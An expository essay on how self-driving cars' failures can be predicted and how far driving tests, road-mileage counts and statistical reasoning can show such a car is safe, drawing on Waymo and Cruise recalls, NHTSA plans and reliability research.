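Nobody was hurt in these freeway incidents, and Waymo reported no collisions, but the incidents are discouraging evidence about repairs. Each time, the company knew what had happened, had recordings of it, changed something relevant and judged the result good enough to resume. A mechanic who replaces a worn brake pad knows which future failures the new pad will prevent. When a developer retrains or adjusts driving software, it can confirm that the car now handles the recorded incidents and whatever variations its engineers think to try. The developer must again infer from these tested situations how the car will behave in untested ones, and it has no better rule for doing so than it had before the failure.

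### The same fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make separate errors, although one who follows another may misread the same row of cones. Cars running the same software are liable to fail in the same way, and the dates in Waymo's reports suggest that this has happened, with five cars in one day in Phoenix and seven in one day in the Bay Area.

An invented example shows what sharing changes. Suppose seven drivers reach a closed lane, and each independently has a one in a hundred chance of driving into it. The chance that all seven do so is

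$$0.01^7 = 10^{-14}.$$

Suppose seven cars run the same software, and one layout of cones in a hundred triggers a fault that affects every car. The chance that all seven enter the closed lane is 0.01. The average number of cars in the lane is 0.07, the same as for seven human drivers, so a table of yearly averages would show no difference. But the software puts seven cars among the construction workers in one night, while the same number of intrusions by human drivers would be spread over many nights and places. Clean results are also correlated, so seven uneventful trips past the same cones by identical cars provide little more evidence than one trip.

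Real fleets fall between these extremes, because cars arrive at different angles, in different light, and behind different traffic. Nobody has published how many Waymo cars passed the same closures correctly on those days.

The clearest known case of one software flaw causing repeated crashes happened in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. When Waymo recalled the software in early 2024, it explained that the system had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup was facing one way and moving another. Two human drivers might also have hit the pickup, but not because of a software flaw they shared.

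Shared software also lets a company fix an error across a fleet faster than any campaign could change a bad habit among human drivers. Waymo corrected one cause of the school-bus violations in more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, including cars that had never encountered a school bus.

### Trouble where people find it easy

Waymo's recalls cover several situations that few driving examiners would think to test. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, from May 2025, concerns cars that ran into chains, gates and similar barriers across a roadway, without injuring anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on faster roads that slowed down for a possibly impassable flooded lane but did not stop, although their perception systems had detected the water.

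The second recall of 19 November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer until something came between them, and then crashed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast site's summary of the filing, dates the crash to 8 May and says that the officer had signalled the car to stop, but passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. If that summary is right, the car failed at something people do without effort, which is to keep obeying an instruction when the person who gave it is briefly out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

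People also find it obvious that they should not drive off with someone underneath the car. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report the following month, the software had classified the crash as a side impact, so it moved the car out of traffic, as programmed, instead of staying put. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash.

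Pulling over after something goes wrong is ordinarily right, and it is close to what SAE describes for a Level 4 system with a failed sensor. Cruise's engineers had prepared for a crash but not for this one, and the software had no general concern for the person it had just hit that might have made up for the gap. The most important difference for anyone judging machines by human standards is that bad human drivers usually fail at hard things, or when they are tired, drunk or distracted. An ADS may handle dense traffic reliably for months and then fail at something no instructor would think to teach.

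### What crash statistics add

Researchers can also look for patterns across many crashes without explaining any single one. In the best-known study of this kind (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving features with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. The automated vehicles had lower odds of crashing than the human-driven ones in most situations, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times the odds when turning.

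Those figures suggested weaknesses in poor light and in turns, but they describe vehicles from several years ago, and the study used crash records without knowing how many miles each kind of vehicle had driven at dusk. In 2025, researchers at Waymo led by Kristofer Kusano compared the company's injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks, by crash type. They found about 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where most difficult turns take place. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different vehicles, years and methods. But the 2024 findings would have misled anyone who used them to predict how later self-driving cars fail.

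An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although the number of its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars.

A more basic limitation of crash statistics is that they barely include the best-documented failures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the freeway closures, so even a complete crash database would show no sign of either. Stop-arm cameras, passengers, police and the company's own monitoring revealed these failures, but each source covers only some of the places where cars drive.

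### Did anyone predict the next failure?

Some officials think the difficult situations are now familiar enough to write down. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, says the agency will define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, with tests to measure them. He told Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that he wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. That aim makes sense only if the important failures are regular enough for an agency to list.

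In nearly all the cases involving school buses, closed lanes, floods, chains, traffic officers and emergency scenes, a person or an event had temporarily overridden what the road normally permits. The developers' explanations are also similar. In the school-bus case, a rule against blocking priority vehicles outweighed the duty to wait. On the freeway, avoiding other hazards sometimes outweighed staying out of the construction zone. In the Cruise crash, the car followed a rule to clear the lane when it should have stayed where it was. Someone who had noticed this pattern in December 2025 could reasonably have told Waymo to look for other situations where one sensible rule might override another.

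We can fairly test whether these regularities amount to a model of error by checking whether anyone used them to predict the next failure. The short record since 2025 follows.

| Failure | Cause, by the developer's account | Earlier public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | New predictions set off an old rule about blocking | None in Waymo's earlier recalls |
| Entering freeway construction, April and May 2026 | Missed closure signs; missed construction zones; wrong priority among hazards | A Waymo engineer named construction as different on freeways |
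| Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes, recalled May 2026 | Wrong response to water the car had detected | None in Waymo's earlier recalls |
| Moving off while an officer was hidden, May 2026 | Lost track of a manual instruction | Cummings had described robotaxis' trouble at emergency scenes |
| Entering closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Still under investigation | The events of April and May |

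When Waymo's freeway service opened, Pierre Kreitmann, a director of software engineering at the company, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). At about the same time, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the Atlanta school-bus incident an "edge case" and said that freeways have different ones. Within a year, construction and police activity had each contributed to the California ban.

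People who knew Waymo's system could predict the kinds of situations in which it would fail. They could not predict which road closures it would fail to handle, how often it would fail, or that a car able to pass one set of cones would drive between the cones of another. Waymo's decision to open the service suggests that the company expected to cope. A driving instructor can also predict that a learner will struggle with roundabouts, but the instructor knows which mistakes to expect there.

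The predictions that came true were about repeats of known failures. In October 2025 NHTSA inferred from one incident and the large number of miles driven that the same thing had already happened elsewhere, and videos from Austin soon confirmed it. After April 2026, the best guess about Waymo's next freeway failure would have been another one involving a closed lane, and the same was true after May. Such predictions are useful to a regulator, but they can be made only after a failure has first appeared.

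Public records understate how well developers predict failures, because a failure that a developer foresees and prevents causes no incident and usually leaves no public trace. Recall reports therefore list only the failures that somebody missed. Waymo may have predicted and removed hundreds of others. Its falling crash rate is some evidence that it did, but the rate would also fall if Waymo found faults after they appeared and repaired them quickly. To distinguish these explanations, outsiders would need developers to record in advance where they expect a system to fail, and then report how often it failed in ways they had not predicted.

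Morrison's tests will have a practical version of the same problem. Any list of competencies written today would include stopping for a school bus. Many of the cars in Austin stopped properly and only later drove on, so they would have passed a test that ended when the car stopped. An official who knows about the 2025 fault can make the test longer and add traffic that the car might seem to be blocking. Before that autumn, nobody outside Waymo, and apparently nobody inside it, had a reason to think of doing so.

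## What can a short demonstration show about a self-driving car?

A short demonstration is a drive or set of manoeuvres, lasting minutes to days, offered as evidence of general driving ability. Press rides and licensing exams are examples, as are most of the tests that officials and engineers have proposed for self-driving cars, so it is worth working out how much even a flawless demonstration could show before looking at the designs of these tests.

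### The arithmetic of a clean drive

Suppose a car fails at a constant average rate of $r$ failures per mile, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it covers $m$ miles without failing is

$$P(\text{clean}) = e^{-rm}.$$

Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. Driven 12,000 miles a year, it would have a crash or a near miss about once a month, and no authority would want to license it. But in a 20-mile test, $rm = 0.02$, so the car would finish without a serious mistake about 98% of the time.

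An examiner has to infer the failure rate from a clean drive. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean drive less than a 5% chance. For a 20-mile drive and a rate of $r$ failures per mile, solving $e^{-20r} = 0.05$ gives $r \approx 0.15$. Twenty clean miles therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the car fails less often than about once every 7 miles.

A short demonstration can still catch terrible cars, since one that fails every 5 miles has less than a 2% chance of passing. But a car that fails every 1,000 miles passes 98.0% of the time, and an excellent one that fails every million miles passes 99.998% of the time, so a clean drive multiplies the odds in favour of the excellent car by only 1.02. A drive with a serious failure multiplies the odds in favour of the worse car by about 1,000. A clean drive provides very little evidence about rare failures unless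 success in the situations it contained implies success in others.

### Impressive drives that came early

In 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer steered for about 98% of the 2,800 miles, while they worked the pedals. The same year, Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich took a Mercedes on a trip of more than 1,600 km to Denmark, and its computer did about 95% of the driving. People supervised both cars throughout, so both systems would now be called driver assistance. The general public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until October 2020, when Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs to everyone.

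The Danish trip also shows why every mile should not be treated alike. Dickmanns's group reported that a person had to intervene about once every 9 km on average, yet the car once drove 158 km without help. If interventions had come at random at the average rate, the chance of having none in a given 158 km would have been $e^{-158/9}$, or about one in 40 million. The interventions must therefore have been concentrated in certain places. Anyone free to choose the stretch could have shown reporters nearly a hundred miles without an intervention, even though the car needed one every few minutes on average.

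In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who later led the artificial intelligence work on Tesla's driver assistance, rode around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the drive had been perfect, and that he had thought the technology was very close. Google's first report to California on its test cars suggests that one perfect ride was weak evidence of this. Between September 2014 and November 2015, the cars' software gave up control or a test driver took over 341 times in about 424,000 miles, or once every 1,244 miles. Many of those handovers were probably precautions, but even if every one had been a serious failure, a 20-mile ride would have gone perfectly 98% of the time. Many of the problems Waymo fixed over the next six years were too rare for a passenger to notice on a single ride.

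A company can also choose which attempt to show. A car that fails once every 10 miles on average has a 14% chance of a clean 20-mile drive. If the company films ten attempts, it has a 77% chance of getting at least one clean video. To judge such a video, viewers need to know how many drives the company made, but companies seldom mention it.

### Driving tests written for machines

An official exam can remove some of this freedom, because someone other than the developer decides when the test happens and what it includes. Proposals differ a lot in how much freedom they leave the developer.

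The University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* describes a licensing test that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, of the university's transport research institute, proposed in 2015. They noted that most human tests cover vision, knowledge of the rules and physical control of the car, and they expected self-driving cars from different manufacturers to vary on the road as people do. If a manufacturer were confident about everything except snow and darkness, its car would take a test limited to the other conditions and receive a provisional licence excluding those two, until an improved version passed an unrestricted test.

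They tied the licence to conditions because they thought experience in one set of conditions would not help a car in another that needed different hardware or software. A car either has what it needs for a situation, Sivak said, "or it does not". This reasoning also limits what the test can show. A car licensed for dry daylight will still meet stopped school buses and closed lanes, and on Sivak's view a test drive without either shows nothing about whether the car can handle them. Fortune (2015) said machine learning could change this. It probably has, since a system trained on millions of varied miles surely carries some skill from one situation to the next, but examiners still have no accepted way to tell how much.

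Henry Liu, who runs Mcity, the same university's mock town for testing self-driving vehicles, called for a national driver's test in 2024. He suggested three tasks in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024): turning left across traffic without a green arrow, halting at a stop sign, and yielding to a small pedestrian. The federal government would set the minimum standard, and each system would be tested in the kinds of traffic where its manufacturer wanted to use it. Liu accepted that no test could prevent every crash, but argued that this one would not hold back innovation, because a company ready for large-scale deployment should find it "small cake". If he is right, the test would usefully keep incompetent systems off the road, but a pass would reveal almost nothing about the serious developers.

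Singapore's Land Transport Authority requires a developer to pass a first "milestone" assessment of basic driving before testing the vehicle in public traffic with a safety driver aboard. Later milestones cover more demanding operation. Passing the first one allows only a supervised trial, so the authority can accept fairly weak evidence without exposing the public to much danger.

The Munich "Autonomous Driver Licence" of 2025 was closer to a show. The Technical University of Munich (TUM), the inspection company DEKRA and two other partners created it for the IAA Mobility motor fair that September. According to TUM's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025), entrants could bring Level 2 to Level 4 systems, with a safety driver in the car. DEKRA would test the cars in July and early August, and those that passed would give public rides for six days on a route with city streets, a motorway, roundabouts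 and traffic lights. IAA MOBILITY's *Experience as a Key Element* (2025) instead described a DEKRA driving instructor deciding during the fair which systems had passed a standardised driving test.

TUM's research car, EDGAR, was to spend three days in February recording the demonstration route, and the university offered entrants the sensor data and a map of every lane. *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving*, TUM's invitation, urged them to "Prove the maturity of your automated system". Koopman said that a driving test leaves out maturity, and driving a route that entrants have studied in advance is an especially poor way to judge it. But the organisers called the licence symbolic, it gave nobody permission to do anything, and the free data made it easier for small research teams to take part. A pass would have shown that a system could drive a known route with a person ready to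 correct it.

German inspectors have since tried something closer to a real exam. Germany approves Level 4 vehicles in two steps, first the vehicle type and then the area where it will operate. Independent experts may ride in the car for the second step. All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* (2026) reports that EDGAR drove one route through Berlin three times while three teams from TÜV, the German inspection organisations, scored it independently with a new method. Using three teams was a good idea because it could show whether different examiners reach the same verdict. But three drives of one route by the same software provide much less evidence about the car than three independent tests would.

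Dirk Stenkamp, president of the TÜV Association, said the Berlin drive showed that autonomous driving is "technically possible even in complex urban traffic". One successful demonstration is enough to prove that something is possible. The article also calls EDGAR's driving reliable, but three laps could not establish that. EDGAR still lacks what it would need for a regular Level 4 permit, notably a system that would let someone monitor it and intervene.

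### Tuning to the test

A developer who knows the test tasks in advance can prepare a car for those tasks alone. Peng (2019), then director of Mcity, described this problem in *Mcity ABC Test*. Tests of driver assistance usually fix the manoeuvre and its exact values in advance, such as both cars' speeds and how hard the front car brakes. Manufacturers can adjust a system until it passes under those conditions, so a pass may indicate very little about how the system performs under others.

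Fixed test values are less of a problem in crash tests of a car's body and in brake tests, because a pass at a high speed also covers lower speeds. Peng could not give that assurance for an automated vehicle, because its sensors, software and computing load combine in ways that make its response hard to predict. It might avoid a collision at 50 km/h but not at 40 km/h.

Peng proposed drawing the numbers at random within set limits. In one example, every vehicle faces 30 "cut-ins", in which a slower car moves into its lane. The speeds and distances vary from vehicle to vehicle, but each gets the same mix of easy and hard cases, and its score depends on how many it passes.

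Random draws partly make up for the missing model of error. If 30 cut-ins come at random from a stated range and the car handles all of them, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than

$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

of cut-ins drawn in the same way. This inference requires no theory of how the car works, because chance picked the cases. Tuning also becomes harmless within the range, since a developer who prepares for every possible draw has built a car that can deal with those cut-ins. The weakness is that 9.5% is a dreadful failure rate for something that happens daily in traffic, and that the result applies only to the range. Someone who wrote the limits for cut-ins would be unlikely to include a pickup towed backwards at an angle, like the one that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix.

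Drawing tasks at random from a large published range gives more protection than keeping the tasks secret. A developer who fails a secret test learns what was in it, so the examiner has to write new tasks before the next attempt.

Peng also wanted tests to concentrate on difficult miles. He cited a General Motors report that some situations were up to 40 times as common per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Suppose a car fails on average once every 1,000 miles in Phoenix, always in a situation that is 40 times as common in San Francisco. In San Francisco it would fail every 25 miles on average, and its chance of completing a 20-mile test without a failure would fall from 98% to 45%. A test track can present difficult situations even more often, which is how Peng hoped to finish an assessment in weeks.

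The gain depends on choosing the right difficult situations. Mcity and its industrial partners compiled 50 scenarios from existing lists by companies and Chinese authorities. Of these, 35 were relevant to crashes that matter and would fit on Mcity's track, and only 16 of those applied to slow shuttles on a fixed route. No track could produce controlled rain or snow for many scenarios, so Peng suggested testing the sensors separately in bad weather. He needed developers' help with the hardest cases, but few would share what they knew. The only list he could find came from Waymo, and it included wrong-way drivers, flashing yellow arrows and joggers zig-zagging across the street.

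None of these resembles the faults behind the Waymo recalls of the past three years. That may be to Waymo's credit, since it had presumably practised the cases on its own list. It also means an examiner in 2019 who borrowed the best available list of hard cases would have missed the problems with school buses and closed freeway lanes.

### The American competency plan

NHTSA asked the public in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) how it could define and assess the safety of these systems objectively. Nearly six years later, it is working on the "behavioral competencies" that its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has promised. In his *SAE ATS Keynote* on 30 July 2026, Morrison said that the agency would attach metrics and assessment methods to each competency, and that any requirement must be "objective, practicable, and repeatable", like all federal vehicle standards.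 NHTSA has begun developing tests and has invited companies to take part at its research centre in Ohio.

Much of the work will fall to a new consortium called ASCEND, which NHTSA is setting up with SAE. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, it will have three years and $5 million. Morrison wants it to produce competency standards within the first year, to support a federal rule. The consortium may also look for ways to measure good driving in normal conditions, and for early indicators of a system's competence that don't require waiting for crashes. Stillman reports that officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA had planned to request public comment in October 2026, but The Legal 500's 19 November round-up, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*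 (2026), lists a workshop on automated driving in early December and no such request.

The law firm Hunton (2026) told its clients that ASCEND was "industry's opportunity to define standards for NHTSA". Developers know best where their systems struggle, so NHTSA could hardly write a good test without them. But a company that helps write the test will know its contents early and has a reason to argue against any task it expects to fail. Whether ASCEND produces a demanding test will depend a good deal on whether its members share the hard cases that few companies would share with Peng.

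Repeatability can conflict with the defence that Peng proposed. The simplest way to make a test repeatable is to fix every speed and position, which would also give manufacturers the certainty Morrison wants for them, but a fixed test is the easiest kind to tune a car for. NHTSA could get most of the benefits of both approaches by publishing ranges and letting its testers pick any point within them. A manufacturer could then be certain of passing only if its car worked throughout the range.

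The *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies*, guidance from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, links each competency to key scenarios in a system's operating conditions and treats the results as one part of a larger case for safety. According to the guidance, this framework should also make individual test cases "more extensible", which means that a pass in one case would count towards others that nobody ran. Examiners make that inference about people, but nobody knows whether a given machine uses one skill to yield to all pedestrians or several skills with different weak points. Developers could find out for particular competencies by using a few tests to predict how the car will do in many others, then running those too. Until they do, a pass covers only the cases that were tested.

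Other governments are also deciding what self-driving cars must demonstrate. China issued a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Britain's draft principles require a car to match a careful and competent human driver. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK welcomes the decision to base them on observable behaviours rather than numerical targets. Morrison has said that European-style standards are too subjective for American law. A British assessor may be freer to penalise strange driving that nobody listed in advance, but only if it happens while the assessor is watching.

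### Trust from a familiar exam

Some people who favour driving tests for machines care about public confidence at least as much as measurement. Liu told Krisher that cities would put up less resistance to vehicles that had passed one. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics* in March 2026, proposes that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. Markus Lienkamp, one of the paper's five authors, leads the TUM team behind EDGAR. In 2024 the university announced that EDGAR had "aced the ultimate test" when it drove through the Oktoberfest crowds with the mayor of Munich among its passengers.

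They are probably right about people, because almost every adult knows what a driving test involves, many have failed one, and hardly anybody has read a technical checklist. A public exam with an independent examiner would also be better than a developer's marketing video.

By a rough calculation, a short clean drive would do little to justify that trust. If a resident thinks it equally likely that a car fails every 1,000 miles or every million, then watching it complete a clean 20-mile exam should raise the resident's estimate of the chance that it is the better car from 50% to only 50.5%. Any larger gain in confidence comes from something other than the drive, most likely from people extending the reputation of human drivers' licences to a machine's certificate.

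Passing a harder exam would justify more trust. Drawing test conditions at random from wide ranges, concentrating the difficulties and retesting after each important software change would all make it harder for a poor system to pass. Publishing failures would also show whether the exam rejects any cars. If every company that enters passes easily, a pass gives the public no reason to trust one car more than another.

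## How many miles without a failure would be enough?

A 20-mile exam is too short to expose rare failures, so the obvious remedy is to drive further. If a fleet covers enough miles in ordinary traffic and hurts few enough people, perhaps nobody needs to understand its mistakes. People who think a model of error is unnecessary can point to medicine, where regulators approve treatments based on their results.

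### Judging cars as regulators judge medicines

In 2018, Srikanth Saripalli, a Texas A&M University engineer who develops autonomous shuttles, argued in Scientific American's *Before Hitting the Road, Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test* that driving algorithms should be evaluated the way the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates medicines. The agency asks whether a medicine works and how bad its side effects are, and a company can prove both without knowing the mechanism. Similarly, researchers often cannot say why a trained driving system works but can see whether it does. Saripalli proposed putting human test drivers and the software through the same scenarios over many trials, and certifying any car that did at least as well as the people. The same test could apply to software updates.

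A count of outcomes has one great advantage over any list of competencies because it includes failures nobody thought of. If a car injures someone because of a fault no engineer has identified, the injury still goes into the total.

Saripalli's version loses some of this advantage because someone has to choose the scenarios. His own choices were good and included temporary construction zones and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights, eight years before Waymo recalled cars over failures in construction zones and with a traffic officer. But they did not include a stopped school bus. Counting results on public roads avoids this problem because the cars encounter situations as often as they naturally occur.

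Testing cars on public roads is difficult because the worst outcomes are so rare. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a given side effect, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000, which may be acceptable in a drug for a serious illness. American drivers kill about one person per 92 million miles, so a trial of cars has to cover an enormous number of miles before researchers can learn anything from it about deaths.

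### The price in miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how enormous for the research organisation RAND. They took their human benchmark from 2013, when 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They then calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that their rate is no worse. The clean-drive formula used earlier for a 20-mile exam gives

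$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept a lower standard of proof, 50% confidence, for components. That standard would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would pass half the time.

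To pass the test at 95% confidence, a car must cover 275 million miles without a death. A car that kills as often as human drivers do would pass only one time in 20, but the test also rejects many safer cars. A car that kills half as often as human drivers has a 22% chance of passing, and one that is ten times safer still fails about a quarter of the time.

A developer could allow for this by planning a longer test that tolerates one death. If $\mu$ is the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the test distance, the chance that an equally deadly car causes at most one is $e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)$. This falls to 5% when $\mu \approx 4.74$, so the distance becomes

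$$n = \frac{4.74}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 435 \text{ million miles}.$$

One death therefore adds about 160 million miles to the test, but the developer has to choose the longer test beforehand. A company that plans on 275 million miles and extends the test only if someone dies gives itself two chances to pass, and a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The company would also have to continue the test after the death without changing its software, which few regulators would allow if the software was at fault.

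Ruling out a death rate worse than that of human drivers is the least demanding goal. To estimate a car's death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Proving an improvement is harder still. If a car's true death rate is 20% below the human one, testers need 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the improvement is only 5%, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so tests based on them need far fewer miles.

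| What the miles are to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than people's, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is close to people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A true 20% improvement on people, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

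Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the figures assume that the human rate is known exactly. Official records may miss a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes, and the death rate from human driving fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving before putting them on sale. Commercial robotaxis have since made some of the required distances practical. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in October 2025, a fleet covers the distances for injuries and crashes in under two years and 275 million miles in less than three, though 11 billion would still take over a century. The count can now be used to answer useful questions about injuries and a crude one about deaths, but the cars carry passengers while the evidence is collected. Drugs are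 tested before they are sold, whereas most of these miles are driven after somebody has already given permission. Regulators can respond by using early miles to decide whether to grant wider permission, which makes the count part of the approval process and no longer a condition for starting it.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis carried passengers. Civil aircraft must have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, and in the early 1990s two pairs of researchers asked whether testing could ever show that software was that reliable.

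Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a simple rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$ this is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer can give only even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure. The same rule applies to miles, so someone with no prior opinion who has seen a fleet cover 275 million miles without a death should give no better than even odds that the next 275 million will also pass without one.

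Repairing faults during the test doesn't remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one set of data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and each later repair removes a fault that causes them less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

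Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that if a flight system had a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce a failure, and testing ten thousand copies would take about 114 years.

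Their hardest category, "ultrareliable", covers systems that fail less than once per 10 million hours. At 25 miles per hour, American drivers cause a death about every 3.7 million hours, so a car that only matched them would fall just short of that category. A car ten times safer would be well within it, but demonstrating that level of safety would take 2.75 billion miles of driving without a death. Counting miles is most practical for cars about as dangerous as human drivers, and it becomes steadily less practical as cars get safer.

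### What the count takes for granted

All these figures are based on the assumptions that the failure rate is constant, failures are independent, the software does not change, and the test roads represent the roads where the cars will drive.

The formulas assume a constant failure rate, but this doesn't require the rate to be the same in all conditions. A car may well fail more often at night than by day, and the formulas will still hold for its average rate if the test contains the same mixture of night and day driving as later use. The mixture and the software must stay the same, so this assumption depends on the ones about roads and software.

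Engineers can list the conditions a brake test has to reproduce, but nobody can do this for an ADS. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that, for software in general, researchers could not say what makes one environment more stressful than another, and so could not use tests in one to predict failures in the other. A robotaxi company can partly avoid the problem by driving where it plans to keep driving, since its past trips are then a fair sample of its future ones. But the sample becomes less fair when a district buys a new kind of bus or the company starts driving on a freeway, and without a model of error nobody knows by how much.

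Failures are less independent when cars share software, as the two Waymo crashes into the same towed pickup showed. If deaths came in groups of three, on average, a fleet with the same overall death rate would have a third as many fatal events, so long stretches without a death would be more common. Testers would then need 825 million miles without a death to support the claim that 275 million support when deaths are independent. A company can look for such clustering among minor crashes in its own data, but there are too few deaths to do the same, so an assessor could estimate how large a group to expect only by understanding the failures.

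Every commercial fleet constantly updates its software, so the assumption that the software stays unchanged is false. In the year from autumn 2025, Waymo changed its cars' software repeatedly, counting only fixes for safety faults. An update had introduced the school-bus fault. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Applied strictly, that would reset the count of failure-free miles to zero with every release.

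A company could satisfy two of these assumptions by freezing its software and keeping to the same streets. The test would then resemble a drug trial, and an assessor could accept the result without any theory of how the cars fail. But the company would have to leave known faults in place for years. No company can ensure independence, because the cars in a fleet share software.

### Giving credit for what is already known

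The calculations so far leave out everything an assessor might know before the test begins, which is wasteful if the developer has good evidence about its design. Littlewood and Strigini argued that only someone who started with very strong beliefs could be highly confident after a feasible amount of testing. The usual way to combine beliefs with data is Bayesian inference, in which the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test (the "prior") and then updates those probabilities with the results.

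Nobody can defend a complete prior distribution for a self-driving car's death rate. An assessor might have reasons to be 90% sure that the rate is below some figure, but no reasons for the exact shape of the distribution above and below it. The shape would hardly matter with abundant data, but when the data contain one death or none, an invented shape can determine the answer.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use conservative Bayesian inference to address how many miles without a failure would be enough in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

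1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. In their example, these are 90% confidence that the car meets its developer's target of being 100 times safer than human drivers, and certainty that no car can do better than one death per $10^{15}$ miles, because tyres burst and engines fail.
2. Infinitely many priors agree with those two statements, and the method considers all of them.
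3. It selects the one that leaves the assessor least confident after seeing the test results.
4. It reports that lowest confidence, so anyone who accepts the original statements and the model of failures must be at least that confident.

When nobody has died, the least favourable prior is easy to describe. All of the 90% goes on a car that only just meets the target. The remaining 10% goes on a car very slightly more dangerous than people, which is the unacceptable car most likely to produce a long clean record. If $\theta$ is the initial confidence, $\epsilon$ the target rate and $p$ the human rate, the confidence that the car is no worse than people after $n$ clean miles is at least

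$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

With $\theta = 0.9$, confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With $\theta = 0.1$, it takes 476 million. An assessor who gives the developer even odds of having met the target needs 273 million, almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock calculated without any prior beliefs. But "95% confidence" means different things in the two methods. For Kalra and Paddock, it limits how often a car that misses the target would pass, while for Zhao and colleagues, it is the probability that this car meets the target.

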